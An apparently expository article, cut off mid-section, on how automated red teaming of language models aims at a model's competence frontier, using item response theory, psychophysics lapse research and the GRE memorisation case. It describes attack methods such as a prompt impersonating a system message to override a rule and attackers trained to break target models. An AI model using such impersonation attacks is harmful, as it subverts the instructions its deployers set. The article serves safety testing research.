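# Adaptive difficulty targeting in automated red teaming and what it misses

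## How automated red teaming comes to aim at a model's competence frontier

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails before someone hostile does. With a language model, this mostly means writing prompts that might draw out an unsafe response and then reading the response. In automated red teaming, a second model or a search procedure writes the prompts, and another program usually reads the responses. Anthropic gives the usual reason for automating in its description of Petri, an open-source testing tool: there are now more behaviours to check, and more complicated ones, than researchers can test by hand.

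Many automated red-teaming systems end up concentrating on tests that the target model passes about half the time. Some are designed to do this, and others do it as a side effect of how their developers train them. There are good statistical and financial reasons for this focus, but it raises concerns about what gets little attention as a result: tests the model almost always passes, tests it almost always fails, and kinds of failure that can't be ranked by difficulty.

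### The loop of generator, target and judge

A *generator* (or attacker) writes a test, or *item*, made up of a prompt or scenario and a rule for scoring the response. The *target model* responds, and a *judge*, which may be another language model or a few lines of code, decides whether the response was safe. In most systems, the generator uses that verdict to write its next item. In Petri, a researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Petri's pilot ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

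*IH-Challenge*, from OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), builds tasks around conflicts between instructions of different rank. The system message, which sets the rules for a chatbot, outranks whatever the user types. In one harmless sample conversation, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of the word. The response says "picture element" for several paragraphs, then uses "pixels per inch" in a remark about screen density. A judge that searches for the string "pixel" would fail this response, but one that looks only for the exact word would pass it, so the result depends on the scoring rule as well as the prompt.

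In the training set, Guo and colleagues fix the high-priority message and a Python grader in advance and leave the lower-priority message blank for the attacker to fill. The attacker proposes a message, sees whether the target broke the rule, revises, and repeats until it chooses to stop or runs out of permitted calls. Suppose it tries three messages against the pixel ban. The first asks about the weather, the second asks for the definition, and the third imitates a system message announcing that the attacker is now in charge, which Guo and colleagues call "impersonation" in their own tests. The target might respect the ban every time after the first message, half the time after the second, and never after the third.

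### Pass probability, ability and difficulty

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. The *pass probability*, p, is the chance that a response to a given prompt is safe. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, estimate it by giving each item to each model 40 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise treats each repeated response as a pass-or-fail trial, with the model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) held fixed.

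A pass probability belongs to one model and one item together. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing, separates the two contributions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fit the following curve to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's *ability*, b is the item's *difficulty* on the same scale, and a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates models just below its difficulty from models just above. When θ equals b, the bracket is zero and P is 0.5 for any value of a. Items with b close to θ make up the model's *competence frontier*, and *frontier targeting* means choosing or generating such items.

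| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | P when a = 0.5 | P when a = 1 | P when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

Discrimination makes a large difference outside the middle row. A model two units above an item's difficulty fails it more than a quarter of the time if a is 0.5, but only about one time in fifty if a is 2. Real safety items vary even more than this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination differs by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark they examined.

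P can mean two things in this literature. Wang and colleagues ask 40 times, so their P describes how one model behaves when asked repeatedly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected a single response per model and item, at temperature zero, so their P describes how often models of a given ability pass the item. Single-response data will almost never reveal a model that fails once in a thousand conversations.

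"Ability" is also a misleading word here, because it does not refer to how clever the model is. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, define "latent safety ability" as a summary of safe behaviour rather than of correct answers. One of their benchmarks, WMDP (Bio), asks multiple-choice questions about biology that might help someone build a weapon. It counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model that knows little biology scores as able. Other benchmarks count a refusal as a pass, or as a failure if the request is harmless.

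### Three routes to the frontier

The most direct way to aim at the frontier is to reward the generator for reaching it. Wang and colleagues do this for safety tests, with a reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half. Similar rewards are used in capability training, where a "challenger" model sets problems for a "solver". *SPICE* (2025) compares several challenger rewards, including one from an earlier system, R-Zero, that peaks when the solver's answers split evenly. Its own reward uses the variance of the answers. If answers are either right or wrong, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's pass rate, a score known as *learnability*. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The rationale is that a solver learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, and a problem it always or never solves gives it nothing to compare.

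*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes how a challenger responds to any reward that multiplies a power of the solve rate by a power of the failure rate. The expected reward is highest at a single target solve rate strictly between zero and one, which by symmetry is one half when the powers are equal. The challenger is therefore rewarded for hitting one fixed difficulty, whatever its problems are about.

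*Computerized adaptive testing* also targets the edge of a test-taker's ability, but it picks each item from an existing bank, based on the answers so far, instead of generating new ones. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traces the principle to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test. Binet filed each question under the age at which about half of children answer it correctly. In Weiss's illustration, an examiner has 210 questions, ten at each half-year level from 5 to 15, and an eight-year-old gets everything right at level 7.5 and everything wrong at level 10. The examiner asks only the 60 questions from level 7.5 to level 10, assuming the child would pass the 50 easier ones and fail the 100 harder ones.

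In the version for language models, a formula chooses the items instead of an examiner. Spagliardi and colleagues' procedure starts with an ability estimate of zero. The program picks the unused item with the most *Fisher information* (roughly, how much one more response should narrow the estimate), gives it to the model, updates the estimate and repeats until the budget runs out. When items have equal discrimination, the program picks the one whose difficulty is closest to the model's estimated ability.

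Training an attacker and its target together leads attacks to the target's competence frontier without anyone specifying that goal. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) rewards an attacker according to how likely a classifier judges the target's response to be toxic. It periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts that worked and resets the attacker to its starting state. Those prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find others. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a single model play both attacker and defender and updates both roles throughout training. *GPT-Red*, from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), trains an attacker against a population of improving defenders. Guo and colleagues keep their attacker frozen, but its attacks still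 get harder over the course of training because it tests each draft on a target that keeps improving.

Co-training targets the frontier more loosely than the other two methods. The attacker's reward doesn't favour a pass probability of one half over zero, and it is highest for an attack that works every time. Such an attack stops working only if the attacker finds it and the developers' repair holds. Co-training therefore follows a moving boundary between attacks that the developers have already patched and attacks that still work.

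Yun and colleagues describe their attacker as moving from easy to hard, meaning easy or hard for the attacker. The order is reversed on the item response scale, where a prompt that easily breaks the target has high difficulty because the target usually fails it.

Without the repair step, the same reward draws the attacker away from the frontier and towards p = 0, because the attacker is rewarded more the more often a fixed target fails. Much of automated red teaming works this way. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as maximising a weighted sum of vulnerability scores within a fixed number of prompts. Such attackers are well suited to finding reliable attacks, but they tend to find the same one repeatedly. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed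 target, it put 86.3% of its attacks into one tactic from a list of 35, while no tactic exceeded 30% under co-training. The three prompts that Yun and colleagues print from a fixed-target attacker all reword a request for ways to find out where someone lives. Wei and colleagues try to prevent this repetition by requiring that the prompts differ from one another and that a minimum share of the threat categories produce at least one failure.

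### Why testers want items near the frontier

The simplest argument for frontier targeting is that fixed safety tests stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models performed close to perfectly on its standard test of requests for disallowed content, and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of progress. Guo and colleagues found that one round of training raised a small model's score on an internal set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working) from 0.44 to 1.00. The problem extends beyond safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation.

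A saturated test can barely rank models, if at all. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined scored above 0.95. Testing is also expensive. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that a full run of modern safety suites takes around 100,000 responses, most of which provide little information about how models compare. For ranking models, or checking whether this month's version is better than last month's, that money is clearly better spent on items whose outcome is uncertain.

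Even hand-built test sets move toward the frontier under this pressure. OpenAI replaced its worn-out test with a harder one. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It was still reporting results on this set in its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6. The set is good for measuring progress, but the GPT-5.5 card warns that its error rates do not represent average production traffic.

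### Three places where failures could go unseen

The *easy-side blind spot* consists of rare failures on items that the target nearly always passes. In the pixel example, a model might follow the ban in 999 weather conversations and break it in the thousandth, for no visible reason. An adaptive test would skip the weather item, just as Binet's examiner skipped the questions for six-year-olds.

Showing that such failures are real requires asking easy questions many times. Forty repeats have about a 4% chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. The judge must also be very accurate, because if it wrongly failed one safe response in a hundred, false failures would outnumber the real ones. And the failures must be more frequent than the curve already predicts. With a = 1, a model four units above an item's difficulty should still fail it about 2% of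 the time. Strong evidence would be a failure rate that stops falling as the items get easier and settles at a floor, the *lapse rate*. Person-fit statistics provide weaker evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use them to flag models that fail easy items while passing hard ones, with the aim of catching models that behave differently under test, but an odd pattern of answers does not by itself reveal its cause.

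The *hard-side blind spot* consists of items that the target nearly always fails, including attacks that work reliably. The impersonation message is one such attack, with a pass probability of zero, so a generator rewarded for items with a pass probability of one half gets no reward for producing it. Yet it is the most important of the three messages for anyone defending the model. Data cleaning can also remove such items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop items on which every model gets the same result. This is sensible when the aim is to tell models apart, but it would discard an item that all 192 models fail as well as one that they all pass.

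Testing for this blind spot requires comparing a generator that seeks the frontier with an attacker that maximises failures, on the same target and with the same number of queries. The blind spot is real if the attacker finds prompts that work on nearly every repeat and the generator does not report them. The generator's logs would then help identify the fix, since it needs only a change in what it saves if it found those prompts and discarded them, but a different search if it never came near them.

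The *off-scale blind spot* covers kinds of failure that the difficulty scale does not order or does not contain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between two factors, truthfulness and strictness in refusing harmful requests. A tester could therefore measure precisely how strictly a model refuses without learning whether it tells the truth. A near-zero correlation across many models, together with actual failures on the neglected behaviour, is good evidence of such a blind spot. Failures for which the item bank has no items are harder to detect, because no statistic computed from the bank can reveal them. Evidence of these failures has to come from human testers, a differently built attacker or reports from people using the model.

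## What test theory says about items far from the frontier

Item response theory lets a tester calculate how much information they lose by skipping items far from the frontier. They lose almost none about the target's ability, but they can lose nearly all of it about how often the target fails easy requests, or about a second kind of safety that the scale doesn't measure.

### How much one response narrows an ability estimate

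Take one response to one item, and let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the response is x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P), where P = σ(a(θ − b)) as before. The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P), so differentiating the log-likelihood gives a short expression that statisticians call the score:

score = a(x − P)

The score measures how strongly a response pulls the ability estimate up or down. With a = 1 and P = 0.99, a pass pulls it up by only 0.01. A failure pulls it down by 0.99, but that happens once in a hundred responses. The score averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information about ability:

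I = a²P(1 − P)

| Pass probability P (a = 1) | Ability minus difficulty | Information about ability | Responses needed to match one at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | about 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | about 0.001 | 250 |

The formula is symmetric, so an item the target passes 1% of the time carries as little information as one it passes 99% of the time.

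Information adds up across responses, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. Weiss gives 0.25 as an example of a standard error at which an adaptive test can stop. That requires a total information of 16, which takes 64 responses at the frontier, about 1,600 at P = 0.99, or about 16,000 at P = 0.999.

An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination (a), so at the frontier an item with a = 2 carries 16 times as much information as one with a = 0.5. But for a target four units above the item's difficulty, the flatter item carries about 20 times as much information as the sharper one (0.026 against 0.0013). A program that prefers sharp items therefore gains even less from testing outside a narrow band around its current estimate.

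In Weiss's simulations, a fixed test was less accurate for people whose frontier was far from its items. With 50 items, all of average difficulty, the standard error was about 0.12 for people of average ability and above 0.50 for people 1.8 units above average, whose ability the test also overestimated by half a unit. An adaptive test of the same length was essentially unbiased at every level. Weiss also describes a study of real patients, which he co-authored, in which an adaptive mood scale using 27 items on average separated people with and without bipolar disorder by 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for the fixed 161-item version.

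### When skipping easy items does no harm

The case for skipping easy items assumes that a single ability governs all the items, that the target's probability of passing approaches 1 as items get easier, and that the recorded difficulties and discriminations are correct. If all three assumptions hold, the tester can skip easy items because the ability estimate already determines how often the target fails them.

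Testing at the frontier can even be the better way to measure easy failures. Suppose a target has θ = 0 and an easy item has b = −6 and a = 1. The curve predicts a failure rate of 0.25%. With 64 frontier responses, the 95% interval for θ extends about half a unit either way, which puts the failure rate on the easy item between 0.15% and 0.41%. A tester who instead used the easy item 64 times would have about an 85% chance of seeing no failures, and that result would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 4.6%.

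So on the same budget, the frontier test gives a much more precise estimate for items it never tested. All of that extra precision comes from the curve, which the tester used to extrapolate from items the target passes half the time to items it passes 99.75% of the time.

### Adding a ceiling to the curve

The four-parameter model drops the assumption that the curve rises to 1:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

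Here c is a floor, such as the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer, and d is a ceiling. Even on the easiest items, the target fails with probability 1 − d, the lapse rate. Test theorists often give each item its own ceiling, but we treat d as a property of the target model because we want to know how often that model fails when nothing about the item would cause a failure.

With c set to zero, P = dS, where S stands for σ(a(θ − b)). The slope of P with respect to d is S, and the information about d is that slope squared, divided by P(1 − P):

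I = S / (d(1 − dS))

If d = 0.995 and ability is known, a response to a frontier item (S = 0.5) gives 1.0 unit of information about d. A response to a very easy item, where S is practically 1, gives 1/(0.995 × 0.005), or 201 units, which is as much as about 200 frontier responses.

| Ability minus difficulty (a = 1, d = 0.995) | Pass probability | Information about ability, d known | Information about d, ability known |
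|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.896 | 0.086 | 8.7 |
| 4.6 | 0.985 | 0.0066 | 67 |
| 6.9 | 0.994 | 0.0002 | 168 |
| very large | 0.995 | 0 | 201 |

The two columns of information move in opposite directions. Adding the ceiling also makes easy items less informative about ability. At 6.9 units, the information falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, because a failure there is now more likely to be a lapse than a sign of low ability. A program that uses the four-parameter model but still picks items to measure ability will therefore avoid easy items more strictly than one that assumes no lapses.

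The ceiling has had a mixed reception in educational testing. In *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, Barton and Lord (1981) introduced it and tried it on four data sets. It improved the fit in only two, and the students' ability estimates hardly changed. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, Loken and Rulison later simulated data with a real ceiling and found that scores from models with and without a ceiling correlated almost perfectly, though leaving it out made the confidence intervals less trustworthy at the high and low ends of the scale. In *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, Culpepper (2015) fitted the model to 7,491 adolescents' answers about bullying and concluded that floors and ceilings are worth estimating in large surveys.

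These results are only partly reassuring for a safety tester. A lapse rate of one or two percent barely changes anyone's ability estimate, so the formula predicts stable scores whether or not lapses occur. The results show that the ceiling can usually be ignored when ranking test-takers, but not that it equals 1.

Adaptive exams have a practical reason to set a ceiling below 1 on the probability of success. In the two-parameter model, a failure on an item with P = 0.999 has a score of about −1, twice the size of the score for a failure at the frontier, so one careless mistake can greatly lower the ability estimate. With a ceiling of 0.995, the score for the same failure shrinks to −0.17. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Slip Correction in the Four Parameter Logistic* (2012) tested this correction in a real adaptive test rather than a simulation and found that it reduced the underestimation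 caused by careless mistakes.

In a safety test, the same correction improves the ability estimate by discounting failures on easy items, which are the failures some testers most want to find. It helps only if the tester also reports d, and estimating d requires easy items. Winsteps' *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, a help page for an item response program, warns that estimates of floors and ceilings may be poor when there is little data near them. According to the same page, many analysts who use the three-parameter model fill in a value instead of estimating one.

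### Two models that look the same at the frontier

Suppose two target models respond to an item with b = 0 and a = 1. The steady model has θ = −0.04 and never lapses (d = 1), while the lapsing model has θ = 0 and d = 0.98. Both pass the item with probability 0.49, which is σ(−0.04) for the steady model and 0.98 × 0.5 for the lapsing model, so no number of responses to this item can distinguish them.

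On an item with b = −8, the lapsing model fails 2% of the time and the steady model about 0.035%. Over a million such requests, the lapsing model would produce about 20,000 failures and the steady model about 350. An ability score would not show this difference. The two abilities are only 0.04 apart, while the standard error after 64 frontier items is 0.25, and the lapsing model's ability is the higher of the two.

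Moving slightly away from the frontier helps very little. On an item one unit easier, the lapsing model passes 71.6% of the time and the steady model 72.3%. Telling them apart there with 5% error rates would take about 49,000 responses. On the item with b = −8, 150 responses are enough, because the lapsing model would have a 95% chance of failing at least once and the steady model about a 5% chance.

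The same problem arises when a tester wants to estimate θ and d together instead of comparing two specific candidates. Suppose the lapsing model gives 3,000 responses, divided equally among items one unit easier than its ability, items at its ability and items one unit harder. Even if all item parameters are known exactly, the standard error of d is about four percentage points, so a lapse rate of 2% can't be distinguished from zero or from 8%. Six hundred responses to very easy items would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

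### What psychophysicists found about lapses

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has dealt with this problem for decades. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two intervals contained a faint pattern. As the pattern gets stronger, the share of correct answers rises along an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. The observer's *threshold* is the strength at which performance reaches a set level, usually midway up the curve, and it corresponds to ability in a test. Observers also make errors unrelated to the pattern's strength when they blink or press the wrong key.

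*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) shows how much one such error can distort a fitted curve. In its example, an observer completes five blocks of 50 trials and a sixth, the easiest, of 49, with no mistakes in the sixth. The observer then blinks on the 50th trial of that block and guesses wrong. That one response lowers the curve's slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the curve has to rise to 100%, but the slope is 1.062 if the ceiling is free to move. A curve that has to reach 100% gives a failure on an easy trial almost no probability, so the fitting program can accommodate the failure only by flattening the whole curve.

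Wichmann and Hill followed this up with 672,000 simulated experiments that varied where the trials fell, how many there were and how often the observer lapsed (on 0 to 5% of trials). Fits that assumed the observer never lapsed shifted thresholds by up to about 8% of the stimulus range and made slopes up to 30% too shallow. More data didn't reduce the bias and only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. The bias was largest when some trials were at very easy levels. Arrangements with no trials above 80% correct were less affected, but their thresholds were still significantly biased.

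Adding easy items to a safety test can therefore make the ability estimates worse if the analysis still uses a curve that rises to 1. The model needs to allow for a ceiling below 1 when those items are added. Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R*, point out that the generalized linear models widely used for psychophysical data, including ordinary logistic regression, can't estimate a ceiling.

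To remedy the bias, Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6% during fitting, and reported that this made the estimates essentially unbiased given enough trials. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations. He confirmed that ignoring lapses causes bias, but he still found significant bias in both thresholds and slopes when he let the lapse rate vary. On his laboratory's page, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that the bias was worst when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli, and that letting the lapse rate vary afterwards could increase the bias if the method had not gathered data on lapses.

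The reason is that different lapse rates can fit the same data almost equally well, as with the steady and lapsing models. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page from the Palamedes Toolbox software for fitting these curves, simulates 3,000 trials with an observer who never lapses. The trials fall at five difficulty levels, and even at the easiest the observer is right only about 85% of the time. The program's default estimate of the lapse rate is 10%, and a more careful calculation gives 7%. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 7% and 10% fit the data almost equally well, and after 3,000 trials the plausible range for the lapse rate is only slightly narrower than at the start. Data from near the threshold can therefore suggest lapses that never happened as easily as it can hide real ones.

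The page recommends "free trials", which are so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. Psychophysicists who work with children also use these trials, which they call catch trials. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked 70 children and 19 adults to judge which of two sets of dots moved faster, and included 16 catch trials in each of three procedures. The youngest children made the most errors on the catch trials. Sixteen trials give only a coarse measure of the lapse rate, because half of all guesses are right and a single error therefore corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5%. *Sit still and pay attention* notes that lapses are rare in general, so measuring their rate accurately takes many catch trials.

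Manning and colleagues also provide the best evidence that lapses may not matter much for estimating thresholds. In their simulations, when they fitted a full curve, raising the lapse rate from 0 to 25% increased the estimated threshold by only 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second, while the real difference between adults and the youngest children was about 0.8. The direct estimate from QUEST, one of their two adaptive procedures, was much more sensitive to lapses. It was 0.19 above the fitted-curve estimate with no lapses and 2.57 above it at a lapse rate of 40%.

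Researchers disagree about how well a better fit can correct the threshold estimate, but there is little disagreement about the lapse rate itself. Wichmann and Hill concede that their method estimates the lapse rate poorly, and say this need not worry them because "as psychophysicists we are not interested in lapses". Prins takes the same view. His adaptive method tests near the ceiling only when doing so sharpens the estimate of the threshold or slope, and he regards further trials there as wasted. In safety testing, a lapse on an ordinary request may be what the tester is looking for, so a method borrowed from psychophysics would need a different goal as well as a different curve.

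### When the recorded discrimination is wrong

When θ = b, the pass probability is 0.5 for any discrimination a, so responses there cannot reveal an error in the recorded value of a. The error appears only when the tester extrapolates. For an item six units below the target's ability, a = 1 predicts a failure rate of 0.25%. If the true value is 0.5, the target fails 4.7% of the time, nearly 20 times as often. An error in difficulty has a smaller effect. If every frontier item is half a unit easier than recorded, the ability estimate is half a unit too high, and the predicted failure rate on the easy item is 0.15% instead of 0.25%.

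A shallow curve and a ceiling below 1 can both produce an unexpected failure on an easy item. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* reserves the word "lapse" for errors that remain where the curve levels off, because errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. A safety tester can tell the two causes apart by using easy items at two levels of difficulty. With a = 0.5, the failure rate falls from 4.7% at six units to 0.25% at twelve, whereas a 4.7% lapse rate would remain at twelve. The cause affects what the tester can predict about even easier requests, though it makes no difference to the people who receive the unsafe responses.

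### A second ability that the test barely measures

The remaining assumption is that one ability governs every item. In the simplest model with two abilities, each item has a separate discrimination for each:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k)

where k sets the item's overall difficulty. The information about θ₁ is a₁²P(1 − P), and the information about θ₂ is a₂²P(1 − P).

Let θ₁ be strictness in refusing harmful requests and θ₂ be truthfulness. Suppose most items in the bank measure strictness, with discriminations a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.1, and the rest measure truthfulness, with those values swapped. If the tester fits a single scale, it will mostly reflect strictness, and the truthfulness items will appear to have a discrimination close to 0.1. Since selection depends on the square of discrimination, a truthfulness item at the frontier will look about 225 times less informative than a strictness item,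 and the program will not choose one until it has used up nearly everything else. The truthfulness items measure truthfulness just as sharply as the others measure strictness, and they look uninformative only because the program scores them on a scale dominated by strictness.

The next table shows the result for a budget of 40 responses, each with a pass probability of 0.5. Before testing, the tester's uncertainty about each ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the two abilities are uncorrelated.

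| Strictness items | Truthfulness items | Remaining uncertainty about strictness | Remaining uncertainty about truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Selecting items along strictness leaves truthfulness as uncertain as it was before the test. Moving ten of the forty items reduces precision on strictness very little and removes more than half of the uncertainty about truthfulness. Every item in all three rows is at the frontier, so the problem does not come from items being too easy or too hard.

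How much a model's strictness helps in estimating its truthfulness depends on how strongly the two abilities correlate across models. At a correlation of 0.9, knowing strictness exactly would cut the uncertainty about truthfulness (its standard deviation) from 1 to 0.44 without a single truthfulness item. At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty would still be 0.87. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between their truthfulness and refusal factors, and at that level strictness gives essentially no help.

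Adaptive testing can measure several abilities if the designers name them in advance. The mood scale that Weiss describes belongs to a 626-item psychiatric questionnaire with one overall score and four subscores. The questionnaire's adaptive version used a bifactor model, in which each item can reflect both a general trait and a more specific one. It used 95% fewer items for the overall score and at least 85% fewer for each subscore. But the designers knew which four subscores they wanted, and the same method can't reserve items for a kind of failure that the item bank doesn't cover.

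### Items the target always fails

An item that the target almost always fails adds as little to an ability estimate as one that it almost always passes, which is why Binet's examiner skipped the hardest questions as well as the easiest. This works for a child because nobody needs to know which questions for fifteen-year-olds an eight-year-old would get wrong. But people defending a language model need to know which items it always fails, since each may be a separate vulnerability that needs its own fix. A low ability estimate predicts that the model will fail many such items, but it doesn't provide the text of a working attack.

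The calculation is very different when the goal is to estimate the item's own pass probability, p. One response carries 1/(p(1 − p)) units of information about p, the reciprocal of learnability, which is 4 units at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. Confirming that an attack is reliable therefore takes few responses. If an attack succeeds on ten repeats out of ten, the tester can be 95% confident that it works at least 74% of the time, and 29 out of 29 raises that minimum success rate to 90%. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand failure on an easy item takes about a hundred times as many responses.

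Finding an attack takes the most resources, and a reward of p(1 − p) works against the tester at this stage. A generator that started with the impersonation message from the pixel example would be rewarded for weakening it until it worked only half the time. That does no harm if the aim is to rank models. But expected harm is a better guide than information about ability for deciding what to repair first, and a reliable attack with serious consequences belongs near the top of the list.

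## Item exposure, calibration drift and other failures of adaptive exams for people

The calculations in the last section mostly relied on an item's recorded difficulty and discrimination being correct and staying correct. In exams for people, adaptive selection tends to undermine this. It uses a small group of items so often that test-takers can learn them in advance, and it favours items whose recorded discrimination is too high. Testing companies have dealt with both problems since the early 1990s, so there is a good record of what went wrong, which fixes they tried and what drawbacks those fixes had.

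### Why the same items keep coming up

An item's *exposure rate* is the share of test-takers who see it. Without exposure controls, an adaptive test produces very uneven exposure rates, because highly discriminating items are the most informative over a wide range of ability. An item with discrimination a = 2 is more informative than even a perfectly matched item with a = 1 for every test-taker within 1.3 units of the first item's difficulty. If abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the first item has average difficulty, about 81% of test-takers fall in that range.

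*Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002) reports simulations of the Law School Admission Test. The bank had 753 items, many of them grouped around shared reading passages, which left 353 units (single questions or passages) to choose from. With no limit on exposure, 38 of those units each went to far more than a quarter of the simulated test-takers, and to 70% on average. A typical test therefore included about 27 of the 38. Van der Linden and Veldkamp add that most items in working adaptive exams are hardly used.

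An overall exposure rate can also hide heavy use within one group. Kelly's *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (1999) describes a simulation in which one very hard item went to 20% of test-takers overall but to nearly 100% of the most able, so anyone preparing a strong candidate would have known which item to teach.

### How Kaplan memorised the GRE

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for graduate schools, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In November 1993 ETS introduced an adaptive version that was about half as long as the paper test and available almost any day. Motz (1997), the judge in a later lawsuit, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. ETS used a single pool of questions until October 1994 and then replaced it with a second. Yet in May 1994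 it had assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools at the same time.

Two ETS test developers warned a year before the launch that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they knew, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. FairTest is critical of standardised testing, and its account draws on the court documents. A 1994 ETS report, Stocking's *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools*, found in simulations that a single pool might not keep exposure low enough when testing is continuous. Stocking proposed preparing several pools and assigning one at random before each test.

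In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the adaptive GRE. Three of them took it between 28 October and 15 November and reported heavily overlapping lists of questions. Kaplan then sent 15 more in late November and early December, in different parts of the country. It compiled about 200 questions then in use from their memories. Kaplan's president telephoned ETS on 8 December, ETS received the list on 10 December, and the two sides met on 12 December.

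On 15 December ETS announced that it would suspend the adaptive test for the last week of the month. It offered the test for only three weeks in January and two or three weeks a month from February to August. It also began rotating item pools in January and sped up work on new ones. It studied how much tests overlapped, how much advance knowledge raised scores, and how to detect suspicious answer patterns.

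The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), published the day after the announcement, confirms the suspension and Kaplan's method, though it gives the number of employees as 20. It also reports Kaplan's claim to have collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. That figure deserves some caution, because Motz thought a jury could find that Kaplan had exaggerated the problem to delay adaptive testing while it developed its own courses, and ETS said it had no evidence that any student had cheated.

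The stronger evidence comes from ETS. *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, February 1995) reported a denial that students could have cheated by memorising questions, on the grounds that the question pools were too large. But FairTest reports that ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that ETS and Kaplan settled in January 1998, with Kaplan paying $150,000.

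The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had greatly improved their GRE verbal scores by posting memorised questions online. At the time, the test still reused questions and was offered six days a week. ETS has since moved the GRE to a multistage design, which Robin, Manfred and Liang (2014) describe in *The Multistage Test Implementation of the GRE Revised General Test*. In a multistage test, the program chooses between blocks of questions that specialists have assembled and can review beforehand.

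### Limiting how often an item appears

The most widely used remedy is a lottery that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985. It separates the chance that the program selects an item from the chance that the test-taker actually receives it:

P(received) = P(received | selected) × P(selected)

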